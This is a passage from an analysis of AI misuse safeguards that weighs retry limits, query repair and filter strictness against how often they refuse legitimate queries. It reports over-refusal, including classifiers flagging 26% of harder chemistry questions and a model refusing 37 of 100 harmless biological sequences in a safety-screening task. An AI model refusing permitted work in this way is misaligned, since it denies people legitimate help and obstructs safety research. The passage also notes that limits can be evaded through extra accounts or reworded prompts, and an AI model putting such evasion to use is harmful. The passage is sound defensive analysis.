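| Where the harmful outputs come from | With a limit of ten tries per person | After repairing every query that produced harm yesterday |
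|---|---|---|
| Every message has a one-in-a-million chance | about 2,500 | about 2,500 |
| 2,500 people a day send one wording that always works | 2,500 | 0 |
| About 3,950 people a day send one wording that works once in 1,000 tries, and each tries up to 1,000 times | about 39 | 0 |

Neither measure helps much when the risk is spread thinly across many queries. In that case, yesterday's 2,500 harmful replies came by chance from ordinary queries, each of which had only a tiny probability of producing one. Even if people sent all of those queries again today, fixing the model's responses to them would prevent only 0.0025 harmful outputs on average.

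The last row also overstates the benefit of retry limits, because it is calculated with the same small chance of success for every attempt. In the Gray Swan attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 described earlier, attempts had a higher chance of success in many cases, and a limit of ten attempts instead of 100 would have cut the success rate only by about half.

To enforce a limit, the operator has to recognise returning users. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* asks developers to send a stable, anonymous identifier for each end user, which would make this possible across many apps. But if the limit is ten tries per account, someone with ten accounts gets a hundred. A repair that covers only a prompt's exact wording can also be evaded, because a rewording can be millions of times more likely than the original to produce a harmful output.

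### When a lower rate isn't worth it

Each further reduction tends to require more refused queries per harmful output stopped. Suppose a filter refuses 0.05% of queries, as Anthropic's did, and misses one harmful reply in a thousand. It refuses 1.25 million queries a day to stop about 2,500 harmful outputs, or 500 queries per output. A second, independent filter that could also block replies would refuse up to another 1.25 million queries to stop the remaining 2.5 outputs, or up to about 500,000 queries per output.

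Safeguards wrongly flag some users' questions much more often than others'. The original classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic exam, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder test for specialists. Refusals can also obstruct safety work. In *BioFirewall* (2026), which asked models to screen biological sequences for danger, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to examine 37 of 100 harmless sequences and 57 of 100 stand-ins for toxins.

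A better filter can improve this trade-off by reducing both errors at once. *Constitutional Classifiers* found that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer legitimate chemistry questions while stopping the same share of attacks. But with any given filter, a developer must still decide how many refusals a prevented harm is worth. Turning away 500,000 people might be reasonable to keep someone from getting working instructions for a biological weapon, but it would be absurd to prevent one insult that way. This is a good argument for keeping the strictest filters to a few grave classes of harm, as Anthropic does.
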